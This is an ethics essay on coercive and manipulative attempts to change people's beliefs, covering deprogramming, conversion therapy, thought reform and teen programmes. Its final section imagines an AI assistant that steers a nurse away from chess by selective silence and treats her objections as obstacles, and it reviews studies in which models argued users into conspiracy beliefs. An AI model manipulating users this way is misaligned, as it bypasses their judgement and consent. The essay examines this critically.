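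Suppose a church hands out rice after a flood. If it feeds everyone and holds a service next door, a hungry family can take the rice and go home. If it hands out the rice only at the end of the service, the family has to sit through a sermon to eat. If only baptised people get rice, the family cannot reasonably refuse baptism, and the church can't tell whether they believe. The second and third arrangements fail Thiessen's test, and the third is much worse. The more desperate people are, the more carefully a church should separate its aid from its preaching.

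But people may convert partly for worldly reasons without anyone having exploited them. In 1956 B. R. Ambedkar, who had led the drafting of India's constitution, became a Buddhist along with hundreds of thousands of other Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable. They wanted to escape caste. A law that treats the promise of a better life as allurement comes close to forbidding conversion for one of the best reasons they had.

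Children are harder to protect because their parents have the most power over their beliefs, and Article 18 also recognises parents' right to raise them in a religion. Bielefeldt adds in his report that parents should give a child's own views more weight as the child matures, and he prefers judging maturity case by case to setting a fixed age. A church may therefore run a football club with Bible stories for eight-year-olds if their parents know about the stories and agree to them. If it advertises only the football, it deceives the parents and takes advantage of children who are too young to judge what they hear. A 16-year-old who walks into a mosque with questions is in a different position, and the imam may answer them. Her teacher should be more careful about trying to convert her, because he has power over her grades.

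Missionaries who conceal their affiliation fail the test of truthfulness, but the harm they do varies greatly. Kyriakaki lost a quarter of an hour, and Martens called any lie the couple had told her trivial. In the hypothetical case of the student Ruth, recruiters hid their church from her, and she spent three weeks making friends before she found out. A missionary should say whom he represents before the listener gives up anything she might have kept if she had known, such as her money, her secrets or her other plans. A Christian in Uttar Pradesh may have good reason to hide his work from the police, but he should still be open about it with the person he hopes to convert.

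## Do later gratitude and regret settle whether reshaping was right?

People who try to change someone's deepest commitments often expect that person to thank them later. Some of the people they try to change do thank them, others never forgive them, and a few are grateful at one time and resentful at another. These later opinions can be good evidence of whether an intervention helped, depending on how researchers found the people and what shaped their opinions, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone was entitled to intervene.

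In March 1975 Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna, followed her father into a Toronto hotel room, where deprogrammers working with Ted Patrick soon appeared. After three nights she signed a prepared statement saying that she would have killed her parents if the movement's leaders had ordered it. It also asked the authorities to remove her if she ever returned to the movement, "regardless of what I may say or do at the time". She returned in late December, swore that she had done so by choice, and said she had signed the statement under duress. Kent and Swanson (2017), in *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members*, note that a few other converts also denounced their groups and thanked their deprogrammers, but later rejoined.

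Epstein's January and March statements cannot both be trusted. If she meant what she signed in March, the police should have ignored what she said in January.

### What former members of religious groups said

Former members' opinions vary greatly with how they left. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas or the Children of God. He found them partly through posters and newspaper advertisements at universities in the north-eastern United States. Two-thirds said they were "wiser for the experience", while 9% felt duped or brainwashed and 7% felt angry.

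Trudy Solomon surveyed about 100 former members of the Unification Church and found that those with more exposure to the anti-cult movement thought worse of the church. James Lewis reported the same pattern among 154 former members of various groups in *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* (1986). He and David Bromley then found that 27% of those who had left without counselling reported at least one symptom, such as nightmares or memory loss, compared with 76% of those who had gone through voluntary exit counselling and 89% of those who had been deprogrammed.

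The writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman reported the opposite. They surveyed about 400 former members, most of whom had been deprogrammed. The deprogrammed members said they had recovered in 14 months on average, compared with 24 months for the others.

Neither survey can settle the matter, because nobody assigned people to deprogramming at random. Deprogrammers may have taught people to see themselves as damaged, but people who were already bitter may also have sought out anti-cult groups, and those groups may have helped them recognise real mistreatment. Surveys that reach people through such groups also overrepresent those who were deprogrammed. Most people who joined the Unification Church soon left on their own, but two surveys of American families, in 1979 and 1982, covered 49 former members, of whom only six had left on their own and 31 had left through forced deprogramming or a court-ordered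 conservatorship.

The psychologist Margaret Singer reported that many of the former members she treated were grateful for their deprogramming and had been hoping for it, because they had felt unable to leave. Some people surely did feel trapped. But most of her patients had gone through deprogramming, and anyone who had returned to the group afterwards was unlikely to come to her. Ninety-four parents answered a questionnaire in an anti-cult newspaper, and they reported that the convert had gone back, at least for a while, after 37% of the forced deprogrammings.

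The psychiatric study *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* covered 50 current and former members who had contacted the researchers about deprogramming. Views of deprogramming differed significantly among those who had returned to their groups, those who had stayed out and those who only feared being deprogrammed. It is hard to tell whether their opinions had led them to stay or go, or whether they had adopted those of the people they now lived among.

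Some sociologists concluded that former members' stories were too biased to use. Kent and Swanson think this went much too far. They examined two court cases and found that most of what the former members said was credible, while current members often lied. But this finding only supports former members' accounts of what happened inside the groups. A woman may remember accurately that her church let her sleep only five hours a night and still be wrong about whether her parents should have had her abducted.

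Steven Hassan was evidently glad to be out of the Unification Church, but this did not make him think that other families should generally use deprogramming, as his had. He joined the church at 19 and stayed for two and a half years. In 1976, after working for two days without sleep, he fell asleep at the wheel and crashed. His parents hired deprogrammers, who held him in an apartment for five days, and he came to believe that the church had brainwashed him. He decided to spend his life helping others leave such groups, and at first he took part in deprogrammings. Since 1980 he has criticised them and promoted exit counselling, although in 1988 he still wrote that families could keep force as a last resort.

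### What people said about conversion efforts and teenage programmes

Gibb, Schrock and colleagues (2025), in *Conversion Therapy Exposure and Elevated Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, studied 703 young adults in Chicago whose birth records listed them as male. All belonged to sexual or gender minorities and were already taking part in a long-running study of HIV risk. The researchers asked participants whether they or anyone with authority over them had ever tried to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Seventy-two said yes. On average, the efforts began at about age 13 and ended at about 16. A parent or other carer was responsible in 39 cases, and 27 participants said it was their own choice.

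Fifty-four of the 72 said the experience had affected them very or extremely negatively, and 18 said it had affected them positively. Twenty-seven had chosen to try, so even if all 18 satisfied people were among them, at least nine of those 27 later thought it had affected them badly. However, the question was broad enough to cover anything from a single argument with a parent to years of therapy.

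Gibb and colleagues also measured blood pressure, which does not depend on how people judge their past. After adjustment for weight, smoking and other factors, people who had been through change efforts had a systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) about five points higher than the others. They were also more likely to say that a doctor had diagnosed them with high blood pressure (18% against 7%). The researchers measured everyone at only one point in time and did not adjust for other childhood hardships, so they could not show that the change efforts caused these differences.

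The ratings leave out some people at both extremes. Anyone who had killed himself could not answer, as the researchers acknowledge, and a man who had stopped having sex with men and no longer thought of himself as gay would probably not have joined the HIV study. Sullins's 2025 survey, whose participants were mostly pleased, instead left out people for whom therapy had failed.

John and Anne Paulk, a married couple who both said they had left homosexuality behind, appeared on the cover of *Newsweek* in 1998. John had chaired the board of Exodus International. In 2013 he apologised and said that reparative therapy had greatly harmed many people. Anne went on to lead the Restored Hope Network and continued to say that people could change. Leaders who recant, as John Paulk and Alan Chambers did, usually lose friends and income, which makes them more believable than someone whose job depends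 on having changed. But Anne Paulk could still be right about her own feelings, even with a job that gives her a reason to say she has changed.

Former residents of teenage programmes disagree just as sharply. Some people who went through the Seed say it saved their lives, while Paris Hilton and many others describe abuse that still affects them. The researcher Mark Chatfield, who had been in Straight as a teenager, interviewed 30 adults about 25 programmes. Some thought their programme had helped them, others that it had damaged them, and some thought both.

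Nobody has surveyed a representative sample of these former residents. A mother who asks a programme for references will probably be referred to satisfied families, and a journalist who contacts a survivors' group will mostly hear from people who were hurt. Neither can hear from residents who died, such as the boy with the perforated ulcer. Some grateful alumni may also have a reason not to question the programme. A man who reached the top level at one of Robert Lichfield's schools helped to punish younger boys, and may find that easier to live with if he believes the school was saving them.

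### Why being glad afterwards proves so little

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman asks when people can rely on the thought that they will be glad they did something. She starts with an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She knew she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should, which seems sensible.

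She then imagines parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. If they do not, he will probably become a happy deaf adult whose deafness has greatly shaped his friendships and character. They will love him as he is and be glad of their choice, so it seems they should not give him the implant. But if they do give it to him, they will love the son who grows up hearing and be glad of that choice too. The same reasoning implies both that they should give him the implant and that they should not.

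The reasoning seems to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under it, if people reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and will be no worse placed to judge then, they should have that preference now. Harman rejects the principle because the parents' later preference is reasonable only once they love a particular person, and they do not yet have that reason when they choose.

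Harman sets aside cases in which the later gladness is unreasonable, such as taking a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be happy with them. Reformers' critics often suspect that the treatment has similarly damaged the judgement of the person who praises it. They are sometimes right, but Harman's argument applies even when the person's judgement is sound.

Suppose that Martin, who joined a church support group and later married a woman, has a daughter he adores. She would not exist if he had never joined, so he cannot easily wish that he had stayed away. His reluctance tells a gay man of 30 very little about whether to join. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses a similar objection that we should not rely on what parents say about parenthood, because they may be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist.

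*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) applies the problem to decisions people make for someone else. One example is an old French circus clown who said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but he was still wrong to break his son's legs. Howard argues that parents may take a child's future attitudes into account only if they consider every relevant future. If the father had left his son's legs alone, the son would presumably have been glad of that too.

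This comparison separates some cases that gratitude alone cannot. If parents could somehow make their gay son straight, he might be glad at 30. But he would very likely also be glad if they left him alone and went on loving him, so his possible gratitude gives them no reason to try. The likely later views of the 15-year-old who had overdosed twice do give her parents a reason to keep her in a safe hospital for two weeks. She may thank them at 30 if they do, and if they do nothing and she survives, she may well wish they had stepped in.

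The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have raised a related problem about public policy. Governments that steer people's choices often say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". But if the steering changes what people value, they may judge it differently before and after, and that standard does not specify which judgement should count.

### Four people on the same farm

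In a hypothetical case, a church runs a farm where heavy drinkers spend six months becoming sober and devout. Nina and Owen ask to go. Pete and Rosa refuse, and their families have them seized and taken there.

| | Glad afterwards | Sorry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked to go** | Nina | Owen |
| **Refused to go** | Pete | Rosa |

Nina's case is the easiest to defend, but her approval before and after does not excuse everything. If the staff told her that nine in ten residents stayed sober when the real figure was one in ten, they deceived her, even if she stayed sober herself.

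Owen thinks he wasted six months. If the staff told him the truth and he could have left on any day, they did not wrong him by letting him try. But they should tell the next applicant about him. If most people who finish feel as he does, the staff should reconsider whether to keep running the farm.

People who defend forced treatment usually point to someone like Pete. He can forgive his family, and he may be right that he would have drunk himself to death. But when the two families acted, they had the same reasons and couldn't know whether Pete or Rosa would be grateful. If Pete's gratitude made it right to seize him, whether a family acts rightly depends on luck. A family deciding today has to consider the chance that its son will turn out like Rosa, and whether he could become sober without being locked up.

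Rosa never agreed, before or after, so her family has the most to justify. Her anger does not settle whether they were right, either. If she had been unconscious from alcohol poisoning, a night in hospital would have been right even if she never thanked anyone for it, but the emergency would not have justified six months of sermons.

### Is regret more reliable?

Other people's influence can produce regret too. After rejoining the Hare Krishnas, Epstein said that she had signed under duress, and the group had reason to want her to say so. Someone who joins a survivors' group may learn which memories get sympathy, and someone suing a programme has money at stake.

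The reformers were usually trying to produce approval. Patrick had people sign denunciations and, if he could, call a press conference, and the staff at Straight rewarded confessions. Someone who later condemns the treatment does so despite this pressure, so his regret deserves more weight than gratitude the reformers demanded. Similarly, a man who says after deprogramming that he regrets joining his church is saying what the deprogrammers wanted him to say. They didn't want him to regret the deprogramming itself, though his church may want him to say he does.

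### When later approval should count

Approval is better evidence after some time has passed. Some of the Americans who came out of Chinese prisons praising their captors soon began to reconsider. But waiting also gives people time to grow attached to the lives they have made, as Martin did. An interviewer should therefore ask him separately what he thinks of the support group and whether he is happy with his family.

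The person should also no longer depend on the people who changed him. A former resident who now works for the programme, or whose only friends are fellow alumni, may be sincere, but he would risk losing his job or his friends if he changed his mind. He also needs to know what the alternatives were and how other people fared. And he must be able to say the whole thing was a mistake without being punished for it. A teenager whose parents can still send him back to the programme cannot safely say that.

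Father Simon, the Jesuit who kept praising thought reform after his release, comes close to meeting all these conditions, since his captors no longer had power over him and all his colleagues disagreed with him. His praise is fairly good evidence that he valued what had happened to him, but it did not give the Chinese government the right to imprison him.

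## What made the condemned practices wrong?

If Father Simon's later approval could not excuse his imprisonment, something his captors did must explain why it was wrong. There are six likely explanations: reformers like them used force, deceived or manipulated people, did harm without achieving what they promised, were mistaken about what was good for people, left no way to argue against them, or insulted a whole group. Most of the condemned practices had several of these features, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered. One way to find out is to imagine a practice without one of its features and ask whether it becomes acceptable. Force comes closest to explaining every case, since deprogramming without it is mostly acceptable, but aversion therapy was wrong even for patients who had asked for it.

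### Force

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument against forcing people for their own good in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that others may compel an adult only to prevent harm to someone else, and that the adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, and care more about how their lives go. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions that may be false or may not fit the person. When the public interferes in someone's private life, Mill wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". But he did not object to reasoning with people, pleading with them or giving them unsolicited advice.

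Coercion explains very well why deprogramming was wrong. Without the abduction and the locked room, Ted Patrick's work would have been a blunt kind of exit counselling, which few people condemn.

Coercion explains less well what was wrong with conversion therapy. Pauline Collier asked for aversion therapy and could have walked out. Her doctors still gave her electric shocks for something that was not an illness, then published her case as a success. *Philosophy of conversion therapy*, from the University of Nottingham, describes a project in which the philosophers Craig French and Andy Fisher ask whether something inherent to psychotherapy justifies the professions' condemnation. A related Nottingham presentation suggests that a therapist can hardly form a proper alliance with a patient while trying to convert him, even without coercion. That seems right about Joel, whose father threatened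 to throw him out, but it is less convincing about Aaron, the Orthodox accountant, who chose the goal himself.

Mill's principle also has a dangerous gap, because it did not apply to children or to what he called "barbarians", whom a despot could rule by force "provided the end be their improvement". Anyone who wants to coerce adults can claim that those adults cannot yet be persuaded. Deprogrammers said this about converts, and the Chinese government says something similar about Muslims in Xinjiang. The principle protects people only if someone impartial decides who can be persuaded.

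Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) describes how people can use force in the name of freedom. They start from the reasonable idea that a man can be a slave to his passions. They then divide him into a "real", rational self and a lower self that needs discipline. Because they claim to know what the real self wants, they can say that forcing him only gives him what he has chosen. Berlin accepted that it may sometimes be right to coerce a man for a good he cannot see, but he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to add that the man has really chosen it. Someone who admits to overriding a man's wishes at least knows that this needs a justification, whereas deprogrammers who said they were restoring the convert's own will denied that they had overridden anything.

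People do sometimes disown their desires, which is a difficulty for Berlin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* observes that someone ruled by a passion he would rather be rid of seems unfree, even if nobody is stopping him from doing anything. If a drinker asks his friends on Friday to lock up his whisky, and they refuse him the key on Saturday, they are acting on what he told them he wanted, not on the wishes of a hidden self they invented for him. William Eilers, by contrast, had never asked anyone to rescue him from his faith.

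### Deception and manipulation

Deception was a small part of what was wrong in Xinjiang. Omir Bekali's captors were open about wanting him to disavow his Islamic beliefs, and their openness did not help him. The recruiters who invited the student Ruth to dinner wronged her mostly by hiding that they belonged to a church. If she had known, she could have taken that into account when deciding whether to go.

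People can also bypass someone's judgement without lying. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in 2014 that the law should recognise a right against severe interference with the mind. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) quotes their complaint that cutting someone's hair can be a crime, while deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. Bublitz and Merkel imagine a government with a tool that changes beliefs and desires without pain, bodily harm or long indoctrination. Such a government could quickly do what the Maoists only partly achieved. They think it is obvious that no government should be allowed to use the tool, and conclude that people must have a right that forbids it.

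Douglas and Forsberg reply that this is too quick, because perhaps governments should keep out of people's minds simply because they would usually do more harm than good. They suggest a better argument for the right, which compares two baristas. One slips a mild antidepressant into the coffee of a customer who looks sad, and it cheers him up for a few hours. The other slips an asthma drug to a customer who is wheezing. Both customers benefit and neither agreed, but Douglas and Forsberg think giving the antidepressant is a worse wrong, or at least a different one, because it also interferes with the customer's mind. Some readers will think the two acts are equally wrong.

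A right like this has to allow argument, which also changes minds without permission. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas says that the right protects against some influences that work whether or not there are good reasons for the change, including some conditioning, such as the randomised prizes in computer games. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* similarly defends a right to form one's attitudes in the light of reasons. Aversion therapy is a clear example of interference with both rights, since an electric shock gives nobody a reason to stop being attracted to women. But Collier had agreed to the shocks, and the right forbids only interference without consent.

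The right also does not cover part of what was wrong with thought reform. An instructor who got a priest to admit that a servant had made his bed was making a fair point about the priest's principles. But the priest was a prisoner and could not end the conversation, however good the instructor's arguments were.

### Harm, failure and mistaken aims

Critics of conversion therapy often point out that it fails and causes suffering. The University of Adelaide's *The inherent harm of conversion therapy* (2023) separates harmful effects, such as depression, from harm that is part of the practice itself. It is easier to imagine removing the effects. A safe drug that changed orientation would remove most of them, and the case against giving it to a willing adult would then depend mainly on what it did to other gay people.

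Thought reform would have been worse if it had worked. A government that could replace its citizens' convictions would be more frightening than one that could only make them recite slogans. Whether a practice works matters more when its aim is good. If a locked programme reliably kept suicidal teenagers alive, for example, parents would have a strong reason to use it.

To test whether the mistake lay in the aim, imagine that Marta, who is 23, has joined a group that plans to bomb a railway station. Her parents, who are right about the group, hire a deprogrammer. They would be justified in stopping her from leaving the house with a bomb while they call the police. But once the police have the bomb and the other members in custody, her parents should not keep her in a locked room until she renounces the group's ideas. Being right about the group justifies preventing more of what she does, but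 it does not entitle them to use force to change her mind.

A mistaken aim does not by itself make persuasion wrong. Religions contradict one another, so many missionaries must be wrong about what is good for their listeners. If they preach openly to adults who can walk away, no one should forbid it.

Reformers should still remember that they may be mistaken. Mill's example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he thought the gentlest of rulers, but who persecuted Christians out of a sense of duty. People who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat themselves as infallible. Mill raises the objection that governments also act on fallible judgement when they levy taxes or go to war. He answers that we may act on a belief if everyone has been free to refute it and nobody has, but not if we have prevented them from trying.

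That answer works well for censorship but less well for patients. American psychiatrists did not stop Evelyn Hooker from publishing her study of healthy gay men in 1957, but they went on classifying homosexuality as a disorder for another 16 years. Open debate corrected them too late to help many of the people they treated. A reformer also needs to be open to correction by the person he is trying to change.

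### When resistance counts as a symptom

In 1949 the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis attacked the theory that society should cure criminals instead of giving them the punishment they deserve. He began *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* after reading a magazine letter. The writer wanted the law to treat a certain offence as a disease, and complained that offenders went home after their sentences and would probably relapse there. Lewis objected that a cure lasts until the experts declare it complete, and only other experts can contradict them, whereas a deserved punishment has a limit and any citizen may argue that it is too harsh. The patient stays until the experts succeed or until he is "wise enough to cheat them with apparent success", as Eilers and Jason Scott were. Lewis thought good intentions make this worse, because people who torment others for the victims' own good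 have a clear conscience and no reason to stop.

Lewis was more right about the danger of compulsory treatment than about his solution, which was to return to punishing people as they deserve. In 1949 English courts were already imprisoning men for having sex with men, and many people thought they deserved it. Limiting punishment to what people deserve protects them only if those who judge have sound moral views. A fixed maximum term, an independent judge and a right of appeal would limit compulsory treatment without relying on any theory of what people deserve.

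Many of the reformers treated disagreement as a symptom, which made them even harder to argue with. Chinese interrogators treated claims of innocence this way, and the staff at Straight treated any boy's denial that he had a drug problem the same way.

A denial is evidence of addiction only if addicts deny being addicted more often than other people do. Plenty of alcoholics do insist that they drink very little, so treating denial as a sign of addiction is tempting and sometimes correct. But a programme might admit 200 teenagers, 100 of them addicted. If 80 of the addicted teenagers and 95 of the others deny being addicted, then 46% of those who deny it (80 of 175) are addicted, compared with 50% of the whole group. Staff who treat a denial as proof would become certain that a teenager is addicted, when it should make them slightly less sure.

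Staff also learn nothing from a teenager's agreement if he has to agree before he can go home. Whatever he says, they can go on believing that they were right to admit him, so they have given up the means of finding out if they were wrong. Mill thought people's judgement deserves trust only because they can correct their mistakes, and "only when the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand".

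To check whether a teenager needed treatment, a programme's staff would have to decide in advance what would show that he or she did not, and let somebody with nothing to gain look for it. A urine test or an hour with an outside doctor would be better evidence than a month of confessions. If the programme also stopped reading letters and gave every stay an end date, a girl who had overdosed twice might be in the right place, and a boy who had smoked cannabis four times would probably go home. In Xinjiang, however, a right of appeal would change very little if the judge shared the government's opinion of Islam.

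### Insult to a whole group

Ashley borrows a test from the legal philosopher Paul Gowder, who thinks a law should be consistent with seeing everyone as free and equal. Ashley applies this test to clinicians and argues that discouraging people from being transgender would make sense only if clinicians believed that transgender lives are less authentic or less desirable. Trispiotis, in *Criminalising Conversion Therapy* (2025), likewise traces conversion practices to the false belief that LGBT+ identities are disordered and inferior, and argues that the practices undermine the dignity of all LGBT+ people. Unlike objections to force or deception, this argument can explain why an honest session with a willing patient might wrong people who are not in the room.

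But most of the other practices would be just as wrong without the insult. Susan Wirth, whose parents hired Patrick, was a left-wing activist, and her abduction would have been no better if everyone involved had respected left-wing activists. Ashley also accepts that if nobody were prejudiced against transgender people and conversion practices worked, the attempt would "perhaps warrant our respect".

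A serious objection is that preachers often tell people that their way of life is inferior, and a free society lets them. Ashley would presumably answer that the law and patients' trust give clinicians an authority that preachers lack. If so, the argument from insult applies mainly to governments and licensed professionals, and much less to a pastor or a friend.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares six real practices with three imagined ones: Marta's deprogramming, Aaron's therapy and the mind-changing tool.

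| Practice | Force | Deception or manipulation | Harm or failure | Mistaken aim | No way to answer back | Insult to a group | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Re-education in Xinjiang** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Forcible deprogramming** | Yes | Often | Often | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| **Deprogramming Marta** | Yes | Perhaps | Unknown | No | Yes | No | Only to stop the bombing |
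| **Open exit counselling** | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Rarely | Yes |
| **Programmes like Straight** | Yes | Often | Often | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| **Aversion therapy for volunteers** | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| **Honest talk therapy for Aaron** | No | No | Usually fails | Disputed | No | Disputed | Legally, but clinicians may refuse |
| **Painless tool used by a state** | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | No |
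| **Open preaching to adults** | No | No | Rarely | Often | No | Sometimes | Yes |

Acceptable practices sometimes have mistaken aims or insult people, so these flaws alone can't justify a ban. Force doesn't explain everything that was wrong with the condemned practices either, mainly because some people volunteered for aversion therapy.

### Is there one wrong or several?

Some people think that only harm matters. On their view, force and deception are bad because they usually hurt people, and a government should not have the mind-changing tool because it would eventually misuse it. This is a good reason for a general rule, but it does not explain why the first barista wronged a customer who had a better morning because of her. It also makes the case against conversion therapy depend on evidence still in dispute. A 2021 Public Discourse article critical of bans notes that, according to the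 American Psychological Association's task force, some people reported relief and happiness after trying to change.

Others think only consent matters. This view explains why both force and deception are wrong, since a person who has been lied to has not agreed to what is really happening. It implies that the state should leave willing adults alone, and *Conversion Therapy Bans and Legal Paternalism* (2021) describes bans as clearly paternalistic themselves when they protect people who have consented. Defenders of this view can also say that Collier never gave informed consent, because nobody told her how likely the shocks were to fail. But if she had been told and had still agreed, the view implies that her doctors would have done nothing wrong, even though they would knowingly have hurt a patient for no benefit.

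A more plausible view is that there are several wrongs, which often occur together, and that more than one of them can be enough by itself to condemn a practice. Trispiotis, for example, argues that conversion therapy combines a risk of grave harm with discrimination. But a critic with six objections to choose from can condemn almost anything, so defenders of this view have to say how much weight each objection carries. Forcing a competent adult to change, or tricking her into it, is wrong unless it prevents serious harm to others. A professional who offers a painful treatment that does not work fails in his duty even to a willing patient. A mistaken aim or an insult makes these wrongs worse, but open persuasion may involve either and still not warrant a ban.

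### Addiction and violent extremism

Pete, the heavy drinker whose family had him seized and taken to a church farm, was later glad of it. Would it have been wrong for a court to send him to a clinic for three months instead? If only harm matters, that depends on whether such treatment works. In a 2016 review, Dan Werb and colleagues found only nine studies of compulsory drug treatment, of which two reported benefits and two reported more reoffending. This evidence is a poor basis for locking anyone up, though better treatment would change the answer. If only consent matters, the court may not send him unless he is unable to decide or has asked for this in advance. If several things made the condemned practices wrong, doctors may keep him for a few days while he is delirious, but they need his agreement once he can understand his situation.

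The answer changes if Pete endangers other people. Mill thought that nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. If Pete drives drunk, a judge may offer him treatment instead of prison. British courts once made a similar offer to gay men, and some of them accepted it. Such an offer is fair only if the punishment it replaces would be fair. Pete deserves a penalty for putting other drivers at risk, but the gay men should not have been facing one at all.

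Now take Karl, a neo-Nazi in prison for planning to blow up a mosque. Even people who think only consent matters can accept his imprisonment, because the state may hold him without his consent for what he tried to do. But they would let him refuse a programme designed to change his beliefs. If only harm matters, the state could use the painless tool on him, provided doing so prevented enough attacks and did not lead to worse abuses.

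If there are several wrongs, the state may offer Karl a mentor, argue with him, and forbid him to contact his old associates after his release. It should not make his release depend on giving up his racist opinions. But if he still thinks that bombing mosques is right, that is evidence that he is dangerous, and a parole board may take it into account. The board should give much less weight to a claim that he has changed, because he knows that saying so could get him out. Usman Khan had taken part in two British programmes for extremist offenders before he killed two people near London Bridge in 2019. The board would learn more from whom Karl writes to, how he treats Muslim prisoners and what he does when he thinks nobody is assessing him.

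## Does gentle and effective influence by AI escape the same verdict?

Nobody has a painless tool for changing Karl's beliefs. But hundreds of millions of people talk to AI systems every week, and experiments show that these systems can change some beliefs through conversation alone. A company could build one that never threatens or lies to anyone and encourages only changes that its users would be glad of. Three of the six explanations of what made the condemned practices wrong (force, harm and insult) would not apply to such a system. The other three would still apply in part, mainly because the system's influence can produce the user approval that seems to justify it.

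### The case for a kind assistant

Elena, a 40-year-old nurse, plays online chess alone most evenings and is fairly content. A company has designed her AI assistant to improve its users' lives, and the assistant predicts that she would be happier if she spent more time with other people. Over the winter it tells her about a local choir, reminds her how much she enjoyed singing at her sister's wedding, and stops mentioning chess tournaments. Everything it tells her is true, and she can switch it off. By spring she sings three nights a week, rarely plays chess and says she is glad of the change.

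A good friend might have done much the same, and most people would be grateful. The assistant may even be the better adviser, since it doesn't lose patience or take offence. If the company knows how to make lonely people less lonely but holds back, those people stay lonely. Anyone who rejects this argument has to explain what Elena could complain about.

She can't complain of force, because she could have said no at any time. Unlike aversion therapy, the assistant did not fail or hurt her, and nobody treated chess players as inferior people.

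Manipulation is harder to rule out. The assistant told Elena no lies, but it kept quiet about chess tournaments because she might have gone to them. She can't weigh options she never hears about, so selective silence can bypass her judgement as effectively as a lie.

The aim is also doubtful. The assistant was supposed to encourage what she would endorse. If she would have endorsed the change in November, the assistant could have asked her then. If she endorses it only in April, months of encouragement may have produced her approval.

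Finally, suppose she says in January that she likes being alone. A friend might conclude that he had misjudged her, but an assistant built to get her into a choir might record only that one approach had failed and try another, much as the staff at Straight treated a boy's denial as a reason to keep working on him. She can switch the assistant off, but nothing she says will count as evidence that it was wrong about her.

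### What AI persuasion can do so far

The best-known early experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), gives some support to the idea that AI can be a kind persuader. People who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, answering the evidence each person had given. A control group talked to it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

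In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. It warned that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers, and the reduction was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two of their own experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

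Such conversations can change feelings too. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a study of 1,224 people, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the conversations made attitudes to Jews warmer. According to Dolan's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (2025), it seems to make little difference whether people think they are talking to a machine or a person.

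The same skill can also be used to promote conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which models were instructed to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants found those arguing for the conspiracy more informative and more collaborative than those arguing against it. But when the researchers told a model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try.

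Accuracy is therefore a safeguard when the dispute is about facts. It protects Elena much less, because fact-checking can't settle whether she should prefer singing to chess.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on political opinions. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. But the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a developer can't assume that training an assistant to be effective will also make it honest.

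The next year, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system increased donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers increased them by 7 pence.

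The AI systems apparently won by saying more, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. One limited to human speed and message length made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt lied to.

Even a truthful system might therefore bypass people's judgement by telling them more than they can think through. If so, its effects should fade faster than those of human persuaders, because opinions that people form without much thought tend not to last. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to almost nothing. The AI systems' effect didn't fade faster, which counts against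 this worry but doesn't rule it out.

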